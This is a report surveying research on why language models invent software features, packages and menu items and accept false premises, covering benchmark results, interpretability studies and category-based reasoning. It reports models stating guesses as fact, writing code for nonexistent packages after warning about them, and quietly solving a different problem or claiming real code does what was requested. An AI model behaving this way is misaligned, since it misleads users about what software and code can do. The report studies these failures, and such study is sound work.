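The models in these studies were no longer the strongest available by December 2026. The best public evidence on newer models is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis. The questions cover six subject areas, including software engineering. The models have no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer.

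A model can therefore answer more questions correctly than another and still have a higher hallucination rate. In November 2025, GPT-5 with high reasoning answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26% because it abstained much more often.

Newer models answer far more questions correctly. On the current Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, the highest of any model. It scored 46 on an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly two-thirds of the questions it did not get fully right, even though it had been told that abstaining was better than guessing.

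These figures combine all six subjects. Artificial Analysis also scores software engineering separately and breaks it down by programming language, but a wrong answer to a software question is not necessarily an invention. For example, one sample question is about which type of error JavaScript produces in a particular situation, and a model could answer incorrectly by naming another real type of error.

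OpenAI's figures show how much a hallucination rate can depend on how a company measures it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. The same revision lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. None of these figures should be read as a rate of invented functions or packages.

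### Do these rates apply to menus and capabilities?

Models probably invent more features for rarely discussed applications too, such as a small data tool, than for Photoshop. The package rates of 4% to 5% are a poor guide to the size of this difference, because they average over every package a model mentions, including very popular ones. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar program usually asks only about that program. CloudAPIBench's tasks with rare functions are a closer comparison, and GPT-4o invented a function in about a third of them.

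Even that comparison is imperfect, because every task in CloudAPIBench has a correct answer, whereas an application may not be able to do what its user wants. In that case, the correct answer is that no such menu item exists. Applications also lack the error messages that helped the coding agent. Unless the model can operate the program, the user has to discover that a menu item is missing.

Another disadvantage of answers in ordinary language is that they can contain many separate claims. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) tested models on 15 questions about code, with a scoring guide that penalised false information about a project or library. On average, models hallucinated in 58.3% of their answers. OpenAI's o3 was among the best models overall but hallucinated in 10 of its 15 answers. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions. They also count any answer with at least one hallucination,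 so they can't be compared directly with the share of package names that are invented.

Invented capabilities are even harder to measure, because code can pass these checks when the model is wrong about what the code does, as with the invented OpenCage phone lookup.

None of these benchmarks measures how often models invent menu items, settings or capabilities in applications, and there doesn't seem to be a public one that does. The small study of PowerPoint and Excel by Khurana and colleagues can't provide a general rate. There is no direct measurement for little-known applications, where the code studies suggest the problem is worst.

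## What happens when the request itself names something that does not exist?

A person who asks "How do I turn on offline mode in this app?" assumes that the app has an offline mode. Linguists call this a presupposition, an assumption that a speaker takes for granted and expects the listener to accept. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of loaded political questions, gives the example "Has Anna skipped school again?" in its annotation guidelines. Answering either "yes" or "no" accepts that she has skipped it before. Listing the steps for turning on offline mode likewise accepts the user's assumption. If the app has no such mode, the request contains a planted premise, a nonexistent thing that the user names as if it existed.

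Correcting a false premise is a different task from recalling a fact. If someone asks which menu holds a real command, the answer is probably in the manual, and the model may have learned it. If the command doesn't exist, the model has to check something the user didn't ask about, and it needs some evidence that the feature is missing. Documentation seldom provides that evidence, because most companies never list what their products can't do. OpenCage published its denial only because people kept expecting the phone lookup to work. Taking the user's word is also usually right. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that most real questions have true presuppositions, and that false ones are much more common in many benchmarks than in practice.

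Language models fail to abstain more often when asked what an invented name means than when asked whether it exists. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into 62,411 plausible new ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small open models failed to abstain on 16.2% of the names when asked whether they existed, and on 33.4% when asked what they meant. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer Google model tested on a sample of invented terms, the figures were 6% and 42%.

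The scoring explains part of this gap. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis", and levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions. A model that explains the phrase from its two words may say nothing false, but the benchmark would count the explanation as a hallucination. This objection applies less to the names of events and creative works, where Gemini's rates were 9% and 31%. The direct question also hints that the answer might be no. Still, the models could plainly identify some of these names as doubtful, and they did so less often when the question was worded as if the names were real.

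### Requests that nobody could satisfy

Dasu and colleagues ran the largest test of planted premises in programming. They wrote three families of requests that nobody could satisfy, 270 in total. Some were theoretically impossible, such as exactly counting the distinct items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named plausible things that did not exist, such as the Rust package `serde_ultra`. The third family mixed misspelled package names, packages requested in the wrong language and textbook problems with a twist. They also wrote 91 solvable controls that differed as little as possible from the impossible requests. In one, a real package replaced the nonexistent one.

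Seventeen open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, each answered every request once, giving 6,137 responses. The models ranged from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, or weights. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged each response using a note that explained why the request was impossible. One researcher labelled 138 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on 94% of the outcomes. That figure is slightly high because the researcher rechecked every disagreement before settling the labels.

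The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They gave sound answers to the other 15% without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. The best model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 23% of the requests and the worst, CodeLlama 7B, on 90%. Only one of the 1,547 responses to the solvable controls was a wrongful refusal, so the models could have refused far more often before annoying people with legitimate requests.

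Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities than on things that merely don't exist. The table shows how often each size group hallucinated.

| Parameters | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

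The difference makes sense, because textbooks explain why an exact count needs more memory, and a model that has learned the explanation can apply it to a request it has never seen. But no principle rules out a package called `serde_ultra`, so a model can only know that it doesn't exist by knowing which packages are in the registry.

Dasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at recognizing what is impossible but not what does not exist. This is slightly too strong, because the hallucination rate for nonexistent things did fall by 27 points, although with only 17 models the trend could be chance. Size is also mixed up with other differences, since the researchers ran the 12 smaller models in a compressed form and the five larger ones at full precision. They regard gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B as the cleanest comparison, because OpenAI built both in the same way. The larger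 model hallucinated on 80% of the plausible nonexistent things and 26% of the theoretical impossibilities, compared with 79% and 30% for the smaller one, so this pair mostly shows that size made little difference to either rate. That may be because both models use only a small part of their weights for each token, 5.1 billion parameters in the larger and 3.6 billion in the smaller.

Size explains some of the individual results poorly. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages, while the smaller MiniMax-M3 did so on half of them. MiniMax-M3's very long reasoning may have helped, but on 28 of the 361 requests, including eight that were solvable, it reached its 16,384-token limit without answering. Reasoning didn't help every model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which reasons, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder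 32B, which is the same size but doesn't reason, did so on 37%.

### Names that look ordinary

The models handled a misspelled package name correctly 86% of the time, but they went along with a correctly spelled fictional npm package 94% of the time. Dasu and colleagues say this is because models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with ones that look ordinary.

A misspelled name is also easier to deal with than a fictional one. It is close to a name the model has seen many times, so the model can substitute the right one and give the user working code without contradicting them. A fictional package often has no such substitute, and the model has to tell the user that the package doesn't exist. The contrast between 86% and 94% therefore reflects both how easily models notice a false name and how easily they can deal with it. If the same holds for applications, a chatbot will usually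 cope with a user who gets a real feature's name slightly wrong, but this tells us little about what it will do with a feature that never existed.

Hallucination rates also varied by registry. The models hallucinated on 87% of requests for fictional Rust packages, 63% for Python and Go, and 33% for nonexistent Java APIs. npm's high rate may be due to the registry's size, since an unfamiliar name there is quite likely to be real. These rates are rough, because each category contains only 6 to 20 requests.

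### Invented parts of real software

A few of the requests named a fictional part of a real product, which makes them closer to questions about menu items than `serde_ultra`, an entire product that doesn't exist. One was for help with `-Zsecure-runtime`, a fictional setting for rustc, the compiler that turns Rust code into a program. It fooled 16 of the 17 models. The larger gpt-oss model's answer described the setting as unstable and said it needed the "nightly" version of Rust, then gave the commands for installing that version and a table of problems and fixes. Real rustc settings that begin with `-Z` are unstable and do need the nightly version, so the model had applied true rules about the product to a setting it lacks. A made-up menu path can start from a real menu in the same way.

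In another request, a developer's manager wanted the code to use `openssl/rsa_fastfactor.h`, a header (a file listing the functions a program can call) that doesn't exist in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Models hallucinated on 76% of the requests for nonexistent headers, and even the largest did so on 68%. The rate was 86% for fictional system integrations, which ask one real system to work with another in a way that it can't. This category is the most like an import from a rival program, and the largest models were only a little better at it than the smallest. The largest models did much better on Java APIs, where they hallucinated on 15% of requests.

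Checking whether the names in the code are real would miss some of these failures. In 18% of the hallucinations about plausible but nonexistent things, the model wrote ordinary code that used only real packages and claimed it did what the nonexistent thing was supposed to do.

### Doubts that don't stop the answer

Sometimes a model says that a package may not exist and then writes code for it anyway. Dasu and colleagues call this hedged compliance and count it as a hallucination; it made up 19% of the hallucinations they found. In another 66%, the model gave no warning, and in 13% it solved a different problem from the one requested without saying so. The few remaining responses were placeholders or contained no answer.

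If hedged answers were not counted as failures, the overall failure rate would fall from 54% to about 44%. A warning helps someone looking for a menu item, because they will know to suspect the chatbot when the item isn't there. It is less useful to a programmer whose tools will install whatever packages the code names.

The three models that hallucinated least attached a warning to 29% of their hallucinations, compared with only 4% for CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, the two oldest models. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to detect a problem and only later learn to act on it. The idea is attractive, but the evidence is thin. The correlation across models is weak, and the judge's classification of hallucination type matched the human label in only 67% of the 42 cases the researchers checked.

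Even when a model clearly declines to answer, its reply can contain false claims. Jung and Gonen found them in 17% of 64 such replies about invented names. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly replied that it knew of no "Delta Air train crash", then described a supposed 2017 incident involving a Delta plane and a derailed train. Similarly, a chatbot might correctly say that a program has no offline mode, then recommend another setting that the program also lacks.

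### The effect of wording

Dasu and colleagues wrapped each request in one of ten phrasings. Requests for a short example "for our internal docs" led to hallucinations 64% of the time, and requests about modernising a service did so 63% of the time. The rate was 44% when the user had a "quick question" and 43% when the user was learning the language. Requests that put pressure on the model fell in between, at 52% when they mentioned a deadline and 56% when they mentioned an instruction from a manager. The 21-point gap between the documentation phrasing and the quick-question and learning phrasings has a wide margin of error, from 8 to 34 points. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so the rates compare different requests, but the order held after the researchers controlled for the type of request.

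A second study kept the premise the same and changed only the words around it. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false premises, such as the claim that the Tesla Model S launched in 2008 (it launched in 2012). When the request contained nothing else, the models corrected 80% to 99% of them. When the premise was part of a routine task, such as writing a thesis passage with a set format and length, they corrected 10% to 80%.

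Those low figures exaggerate the problem. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of each task and recorded a failure if the model fully accepted the premise in any of them. GPT-5.1 failed on 90% of the premises by this count, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 32%. In a separate experiment that combined the same elements but apparently used one version per premise, the two models fully accepted 30% and 4%. The wording still matters, because GPT-5.1 accepted fewer than 1% of the premises when the request had no task around it.

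In the same experiment, details about the user, such as being a student or an analyst, hardly changed the results. A length limit raised full acceptance by about 9 points on average, and a request to leave out extra commentary raised it by about 10. Gemini 3 Flash accepted more premises with a limit of 3,000 words than with a limit of 50, so lack of room for a correction doesn't fully explain the effect of the length limit.

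Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found a similar pattern with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models agreed with false claims more often as the phrasing became more insistent. Even with reasoning switched on, they failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims when the user demanded an article.

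These studies suggest that the kind of output matters more than who is asking. A model can easily answer a question with "it can't do that", but a documentation page, a thesis paragraph or an article has no natural place for an objection, and the model tends to write what the user requested. Most people who ask a chatbot about a menu are asking a question, so they are less likely to get an invented feature. The risk may be higher with a support bot if the company has told it to keep its replies short and stick to the steps.

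The high correction rates for plain questions don't carry over to obscure software. Chen and colleagues used premises that mostly contradicted information the models had learned, and they report internal signs that one model detected the error even when its answer accepted the premise. A model that has learned little about a program may be unable to detect such an error. Of the false premises, the models had the most trouble rejecting those about nonexistent product versions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, accepted 26 of 38 of these when they were part of a task, but only 24 of 85 that credited an achievement to the wrong person.

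### Are newer models better at this?

Dasu and colleagues did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude, gave the models no tools and took one answer per request, so their rates don't apply to the chatbots most people use. The evidence on those chatbots comes mainly from questions unrelated to software features, and it shows large but uneven gains.

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, asks 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense. According to Steel.dev, 40 of them concern software. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports how often each model clearly rejected these questions. OpenAI's models improved from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then slipped to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's went from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one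 of the three judges, which may have helped its score, but not enough to explain so large a lead. Extra reasoning did not reliably help and made several families of models worse.

Arena concludes that rejecting nonsense depends on how developers train a model and doesn't simply come with scale. *IRB* (2026), which describes a way to generate factual benchmarks automatically, also suggests this. It divides its questions into four groups. On questions with true premises, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored within four points of each other in three of the groups. On questions with false premises, GPT-4.1 scored below 4% in three groups and 100% in the fourth, which probably contained very few questions. GPT-5 scored at least 36% in all four. GPT-5 had therefore improved much more at correcting users than at answering most of the ordinary questions.

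Other results show no steady progress. When Jung and Gonen asked what invented terms meant, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to abstain 33% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 37% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 42%. The newer models did better on some other questions, including those asking when a nonexistent event took place. Small models vary too. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that one that runs on the user's own device made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, while a Llama model of comparable size did so for about 13%. The on-device model wrongly refused fewer than 1% of the answerable questions, so like the models that Dasu and colleagues tested, it could have been much more cautious.

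Anthropic tests its models by asking about the same false premise twice, once as "Does X exist?" and once as "How is X usually applied?" A model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a score of 80%, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 did better than Mythos Preview but worse than Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model. Mythos 5 was also more likely than Opus 4.8 to invent the contents of something the user mentioned but hadn't supplied, such as a missing attachment. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 being more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, lists no false-premise test but says that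 the newer model declines to answer factual questions even less often.

The June report also includes the closed-model test that comes closest to asking about an invented feature. Anthropic asked models for the exact command to run a tool they had not seen in training. With no way to look it up, Mythos 5 answered in every case that it didn't know. In a second version, the user quoted a slightly wrong command from a teammate, and the model had tools for checking it. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, whereas Mythos 5 was more likely to run the teammate's command and correct itself afterwards.

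## How does the type of product lead a model to a feature the product lacks?

Suppose nine in ten video editors can generate captions automatically, and someone asks a chatbot how to do this in a little-known editor that can't. The chatbot's training text contained only a few pages about this editor, none of which mentioned captions. A careful reader of the same pages could still estimate how likely the editor is to have the feature.

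The figures in this example are made up. Before considering the pages, the reader puts the odds that the editor has captions at 9 to 1 in favour. If the editor has captions, a few pages could easily leave them out, say 60% of the time. If it has none, the pages would never mention them. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of the probabilities of no mention, 0.6 to 1, gives 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 to 1, or a probability of about 84% that the editor has captions.

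Thorough documentation would reverse the conclusion. If the training text had included a full manual and years of tutorials, the chance that it would never mention captions for an editor that had them would be perhaps 2%. The odds that the editor has captions would then be 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 to 1, and the probability would fall to about 15%.

With only a few pages to go on, guessing that the editor has captions is therefore reasonable. A chatbot that replied "most editors can do this, so yours probably can too" would be giving fair advice. The mistake is stating the guess as fact. Giving a menu path makes this worse because it adds another guess. If there were an even chance that an editor with captions kept them in the menu the chatbot named, the whole instruction would be right only about 42% of the time.

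The errors are also concentrated in obscure products that lack a feature typical of their type. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 obscure video editors, 900 have captions and 100 don't. The few pages about each editor don't mention captions for 540 of the editors that have them, or for any of the 100 that don't. A chatbot that answered yes for all 640 would be right 84% of the time, but wrong about every editor without captions. If the editors were thoroughly documented, the pages would omit captions for only 18 of the editors that have them. The chatbot should then answer no when captions aren't mentioned, which would be wrong only 18 times.

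Models should be much less likely to invent a feature that is rare among similar products. If only one in ten editors had captions, the same few pages that don't mention them would leave a probability of about 6% that the editor has them. A category prior should therefore mostly produce features that rival products have. ASCII import in Soundslice and bug reporting in the ChatGPT app fit this pattern, although believable inventions are also the most likely to be discovered.

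### The missing record of what products cannot do

This calculation assumes that the reader notices when documentation doesn't mention a feature and gives that omission the right weight, which may be hard for a language model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and an omission leaves no text to predict. To learn from an omission, the model would have to compare what many pages cover with an estimate of what they would cover if the product had the feature. If it ignored the omission altogether, it would put the chance of captions at 90% even for the best-documented editor. Researchers don't seem to have measured how well models account for such omissions in software documentation.

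One line in the manual saying that the editor cannot generate captions would make the feature's absence clear, but companies rarely write such lines. Collections of everyday knowledge built for AI systems have a similar gap. In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) observe that these collections include some general statements, such as "birds can fly", but seldom list the exceptions, such as penguins and newborn birds. The comparison is loose, because the web contains plenty of information about penguins.

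Web pages also document some of what software can't do. Reviewers publish comparison charts, and users ask on forums for features that turn out to be missing. For example, a model trained on the proposal to add ASCII import to MuseScore could learn that the program lacked the feature at the time. But such records are more common for popular products, since an obscure editor has few users to complain about missing features.

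### How typical answers gain support inside a model

A model might arrive at the typical answer without anything like this calculation. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023), an early study of how models recall facts, shows one way this could happen. It examines how Pythia-2.8b, a small model by today's standards, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

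Models of this kind consist of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, which transforms the information held at each word. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score for each possible next token. Because the total is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each component added to the score for "Italy". Chughtai and colleagues also split each head's contribution according to the words of the prompt it came from. They found four sources of support for the right answer:

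| Component | Words it mainly draws on | What it promotes | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Many countries | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | Italy, along with many other countries | 27% |
| MLPs | The last word, where the answer forms | Many countries | 30% |

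The shares are averages over all the prompts and leave out several components that lowered scores.

Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. One still promoted "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from. Relation heads promoted mostly the same countries whichever landmark the prompt named. The model answered "Italy" because all four sources supported it, although most individual components could not have singled it out alone.

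The model's wrong answers fit this account, because most were the same kind of thing as the correct answer. For the Colosseum, it ranked Italy first, followed by Albania and Rome. For the university where Stephen Hawking was a professor, it ranked Cambridge first, followed by Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford.

If the model knew nothing about a subject, the subject heads would add little, while the relation heads and MLPs would presumably still promote typical answers. There is a hint of this in the study, where the heads that extract an athlete's sport extracted none for Hawking. But the researchers did not test unfamiliar subjects, because they kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten choices.

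One of their ten relations was the maker of a product, with nine examples such as Windows 10. When they removed the relation heads' direct contributions to the scores, the model's loss, which rises as the right answer becomes less probable, increased by 578%. Removing the subject heads' direct contributions increased it by 112%. The wording of the question clearly contributed a lot to the model's answers, though nine examples is a very small sample and the order of these effects was different for some other relations.

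The study used only 106 prompts, mostly with one-word answers, whereas a menu path takes many tokens. The heads' roles were also less distinct in Pythia-6.9b, a larger model. Its relation heads often favoured the right sport for a particular athlete, because information about the athlete had already moved to the words of the question. When the researchers blocked that movement, the most important of these heads went back to promoting the same sports for every athlete. The researchers expect larger models to use more sophisticated methods, and current models are far larger than either of these.

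### The question or the product?

The relation heads respond to the wording of a question, while a category prior depends on the model having some idea of what type of product it is. If someone asks how to add captions in a spreadsheet program, the word "captions" alone makes caption-related menu names more likely in the reply. In most real questions, both make such names more likely, because people tend to ask for captions in video editors. We therefore can't tell from an invented menu item which of them produced it.

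*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) separates similar influences on a model's answers about people. It describes a model completing "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows "was born in" in training text. A model may also say that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea because the name looks Korean. The London answer comes from the wording of the prompt. The South Korea answer is much closer to a category prior, because the model infers a type from the name and answers from that type.

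Some of these guesses are right, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model knew the fact. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts such as the form of a name. Similarly, if nine in ten video editors have captions, a chatbot that knows nothing about any particular editor can answer yes every time and appear well informed.

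Guessing and recall also looked different inside the three older models tested. MLPs in the middle layers were important for recalling memorised facts, as earlier studies had found, while late MLPs at the last word of the prompt mattered more for guesses, including those based on names. This suggests that a guess from a product's type might leave a recognisable trace, although no one appears to have looked for it in questions about software.

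Models guess more on some kinds of question than on others. To find out why, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SyntHal, a benchmark described in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. It has 3,000 prompts about made-up subjects, 200 for each of 15 kinds of question. One example is which country Tedoso Hall is in. The model should decline to answer, and any specific answer counts as a hallucination. A check against Wikipedia and Wikidata found no problem with 2,995 of the prompts.

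The researchers wanted to know whether hallucination depends on how simply a model encodes the relation between subject and answer. A model represents each name internally as a long list of numbers. For some relations, a single formula turns the list for any subject into something close to the list for its answer:

predicted answer = W × subject + b

W is a table of numbers and b is a list. The researchers estimated both from known examples of the relation, then applied the formula to examples they had held back. Their linearity score measures how much more similar the formula's prediction is to the true answer than the subject's own list is. In their examples, the score is 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a product's maker and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

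Models hallucinated more often on the more linear relations. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and hallucination rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so linearity accounts for roughly a third to 70% of the variation among relations in those models. The correlation was 0.90 in a model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion.

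Lu and colleagues propose that a linear relation lets the model produce a plausible answer easily, even when it has no information about the subject. If the answer should be a country, the relation's formula leads to the region of the model's internal space where countries lie, so the model names one. No such formula links a company to its chief executive, so the model is more likely to abstain. Abstention also depends on signals that a name is familiar, but all the subjects here were made up, so familiarity is unlikely to explain much of the difference between relations.

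The same pattern appeared when the models answered wrongly about real subjects. The more linear a relation was, the more of the wrong answers were real things of the right kind, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. The models often made up names when the relation was less linear. When asked who developed the iISO flash shoe, which holds a flash on a camera, one model answered Nike. The word "shoe" may have led it to name a typical maker of footwear instead of camera equipment.

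This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers measured correlations and didn't change anything inside the models. Linear relations may also have fewer possible answers. There are only about 200 countries, whereas a chief executive could have almost any name, so a country is easier to guess whatever the model's internal structure. Linearity still helped to predict hallucination after the researchers allowed for simple measures of the number of possible answers, but they say they couldn't fully separate the two effects.

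Lu and colleagues varied the relation but not how common an answer was within a type. For invented features, their result is therefore mainly about the effect of the question, and only suggests that a model relies on what is common in a category. A model may be able to fill in a command's place in a menu easily, since so many programs put Import under File, but none of the 15 relations was about menus.

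### From a category to its members

Psychologists call it category-based induction when people extend a property from one member of a category to others. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) describes the classic finding that people more readily conclude that all birds have a new property after hearing that robins have it than after hearing that penguins do, because robins are more typical birds.

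A category prior works in the opposite direction, from the category to a member. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested this in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, using nonsense properties so the models could not draw on stored facts. They asked, for example, whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters extended the property to members of the category and withheld it from other things 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

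The models were also more likely to answer yes when the item resembled the category. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was based on people's judgments, and 0.26 to 0.42 when it was based on how words appear in text. Similarity also explained many of the models' mistakes, including cases where they extended a property to something outside the category. If the same is true for software, a model will most readily attribute captions to a program that resembles a typical video editor. It may also attribute them to a screen recorder, which is similar to a video editor but isn't one.

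Text seldom states how common a feature is. A tutorial is more likely to contain "video editors let you add captions" than "90% of video editors do". Linguists call the first kind of sentence a generic, and *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the hallmark of generics as tolerating exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. Likewise, the sentence about editors can be true even if a particular editor has no captions, and a reader can't tell from it how many editors lack them.

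People often treat generics, such as "ducks lay eggs", as if they had no exceptions. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) summarises psychological experiments in which participants accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, even though male ducks don't. Allaway and colleagues then tested whether language models do something similar. One problem gave the premises that sheep have horns and that a Yeb is a sheep, and asked whether it logically followed that a Yeb has horns. It doesn't, because "sheep have horns" allows for hornless sheep.

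The next table shows how often three older models accepted such inferences, first with the generic alone and then with an added exception, such as sheep whose owners had removed their horns for safety. The figures combine positive and negative conclusions. Rejecting a negative conclusion, such as "a Yeb does not have horns", counted as accepting the inference.

| Model | Generic alone | With an exception |
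|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 27% |
| GPT-3 | 96% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 85% |

The exception had a large effect on two of the models, although it contained no information about whether the Yeb still had its horns. It may have worked as a reminder that exceptions exist. It affected GPT-4 much less, which is defensible as everyday reasoning, since most sheep in the example would still have horns. But the task was to judge what followed logically, and GPT-4 did worst by that standard.

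Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, found that newer models do distinguish a generic from a universal statement. They began with ten models that can process images, but only the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL passed their preliminary tests. They told these two models that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had a made-up property, then asked whether a particular bear had it. Both models were most likely to say yes after "all bears", less likely after "bears" and least likely after "some bears", the same order that psychologists have found in people.

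Generics about inanimate things had less influence than generics about animals. Software is inanimate, so experiments using generics about sheep and bears may overstate how strongly a sentence about video editors affects a model's answer about a particular one. But the inanimate categories in the study were physical objects, and software could differ from those too.

These experiments directly test whether models apply a generalisation about a category to one of its members, and they give strong evidence that models do. They are only indirect evidence about invented features, because the researchers put the generalisation in the prompt. A chatbot answering a question about captions has to supply it from its own weights, and may also have some real information about the product that suggests otherwise.

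### Famous rivals and strong associations

A model may also take its answer from one famous product. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that common knowledge can displace rarer knowledge even when all the training text is true. In the paper's example, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. His association with North Korea was strong enough to outweigh the word "singer".

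They studied the effect by training models on artificial statements. Pairs of statements shared most of their tokens but differed in a short distinguishing part and in the answer. One statement in each pair was more common, by a ratio that ranged from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that answer to the prompt it belonged to. They found that this relative rate, R, followed a simple law:

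R = α log(P / P₀)

P is the ratio of the common statement to the rare one, and α and P₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to the rate as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. The rate also rose when the distinguishing part was a smaller share of the prompt.

Questions about software often have this structure. "How do I add captions in this editor?" differs between editors only in the name, and a market leader's name may appear thousands of times as often as a small competitor's. The model could then give the market leader's answer to a question about the competitor. Something similar may have happened when models kept writing `create` for Instant, as they would for better-known databases. If an invented menu path matches only one famous program, overshadowing explains it better than a category prior does, but a path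 that many editors share is consistent with both.

The experiments only suggest that this happens with missing features. In the artificial data, the model had seen the rare fact that a more common one displaced. When a feature doesn't exist, the training data may never say so, which would leave nothing to displace. Zhang and colleagues also found that overshadowing increased with model size, but Dasu and colleagues found that larger models hallucinated less about nonexistent packages. Both results can be right, because Zhang and colleagues kept the training data the same across model sizes, whereas developers usually train larger models on more and better data.

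The experiment closest to a direct test of the category prior uses people's surnames in place of product types and their personal attributes in place of features. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and gave each one six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. They linked surnames to particular attributes with a strength they could set from 0 to 1. At 0.9, a surname determined the attribute nine times in ten, and otherwise the attribute was random.

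They trained small models on half of these people and taught them to reply "I don't know" about people they had not seen. Then they asked about 5,000 new people whose names followed the same pattern. The stronger the link between surnames and attributes, the less often the models said they didn't know. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. Stronger links also made the models worse at recalling facts about people they had learned about.

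This is good evidence that a strong regularity can cause a model to answer when it should abstain, because the researchers changed only the strength of the link. But they didn't test invented features. Every person in the data had a birth city, so the model only had to choose which one to name, whereas a product may not have captions at all. The models were also far smaller than those behind current chatbots.

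Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, using short factual questions. They could not control the training data, so they estimated each association's strength from how often the things named in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those named in the answer. When the association was stronger, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently. This evidence is weaker because things also appear together when they really are connected, and a model has good reason to be confident about real connections.

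More worryingly, Wang and colleagues found that hallucinations were harder to detect when the link between surnames and attributes was strong. They tried several detection methods, including measures of the model's uncertainty and probes of its internal activity. In the small models, most of these methods failed when the link was strong. In the two larger open models they tested this way, the methods also did worse as the link grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance for the strongest link. If product types have the same effect, a chatbot will sound most confident about an invented feature when nearly every rival product has it.

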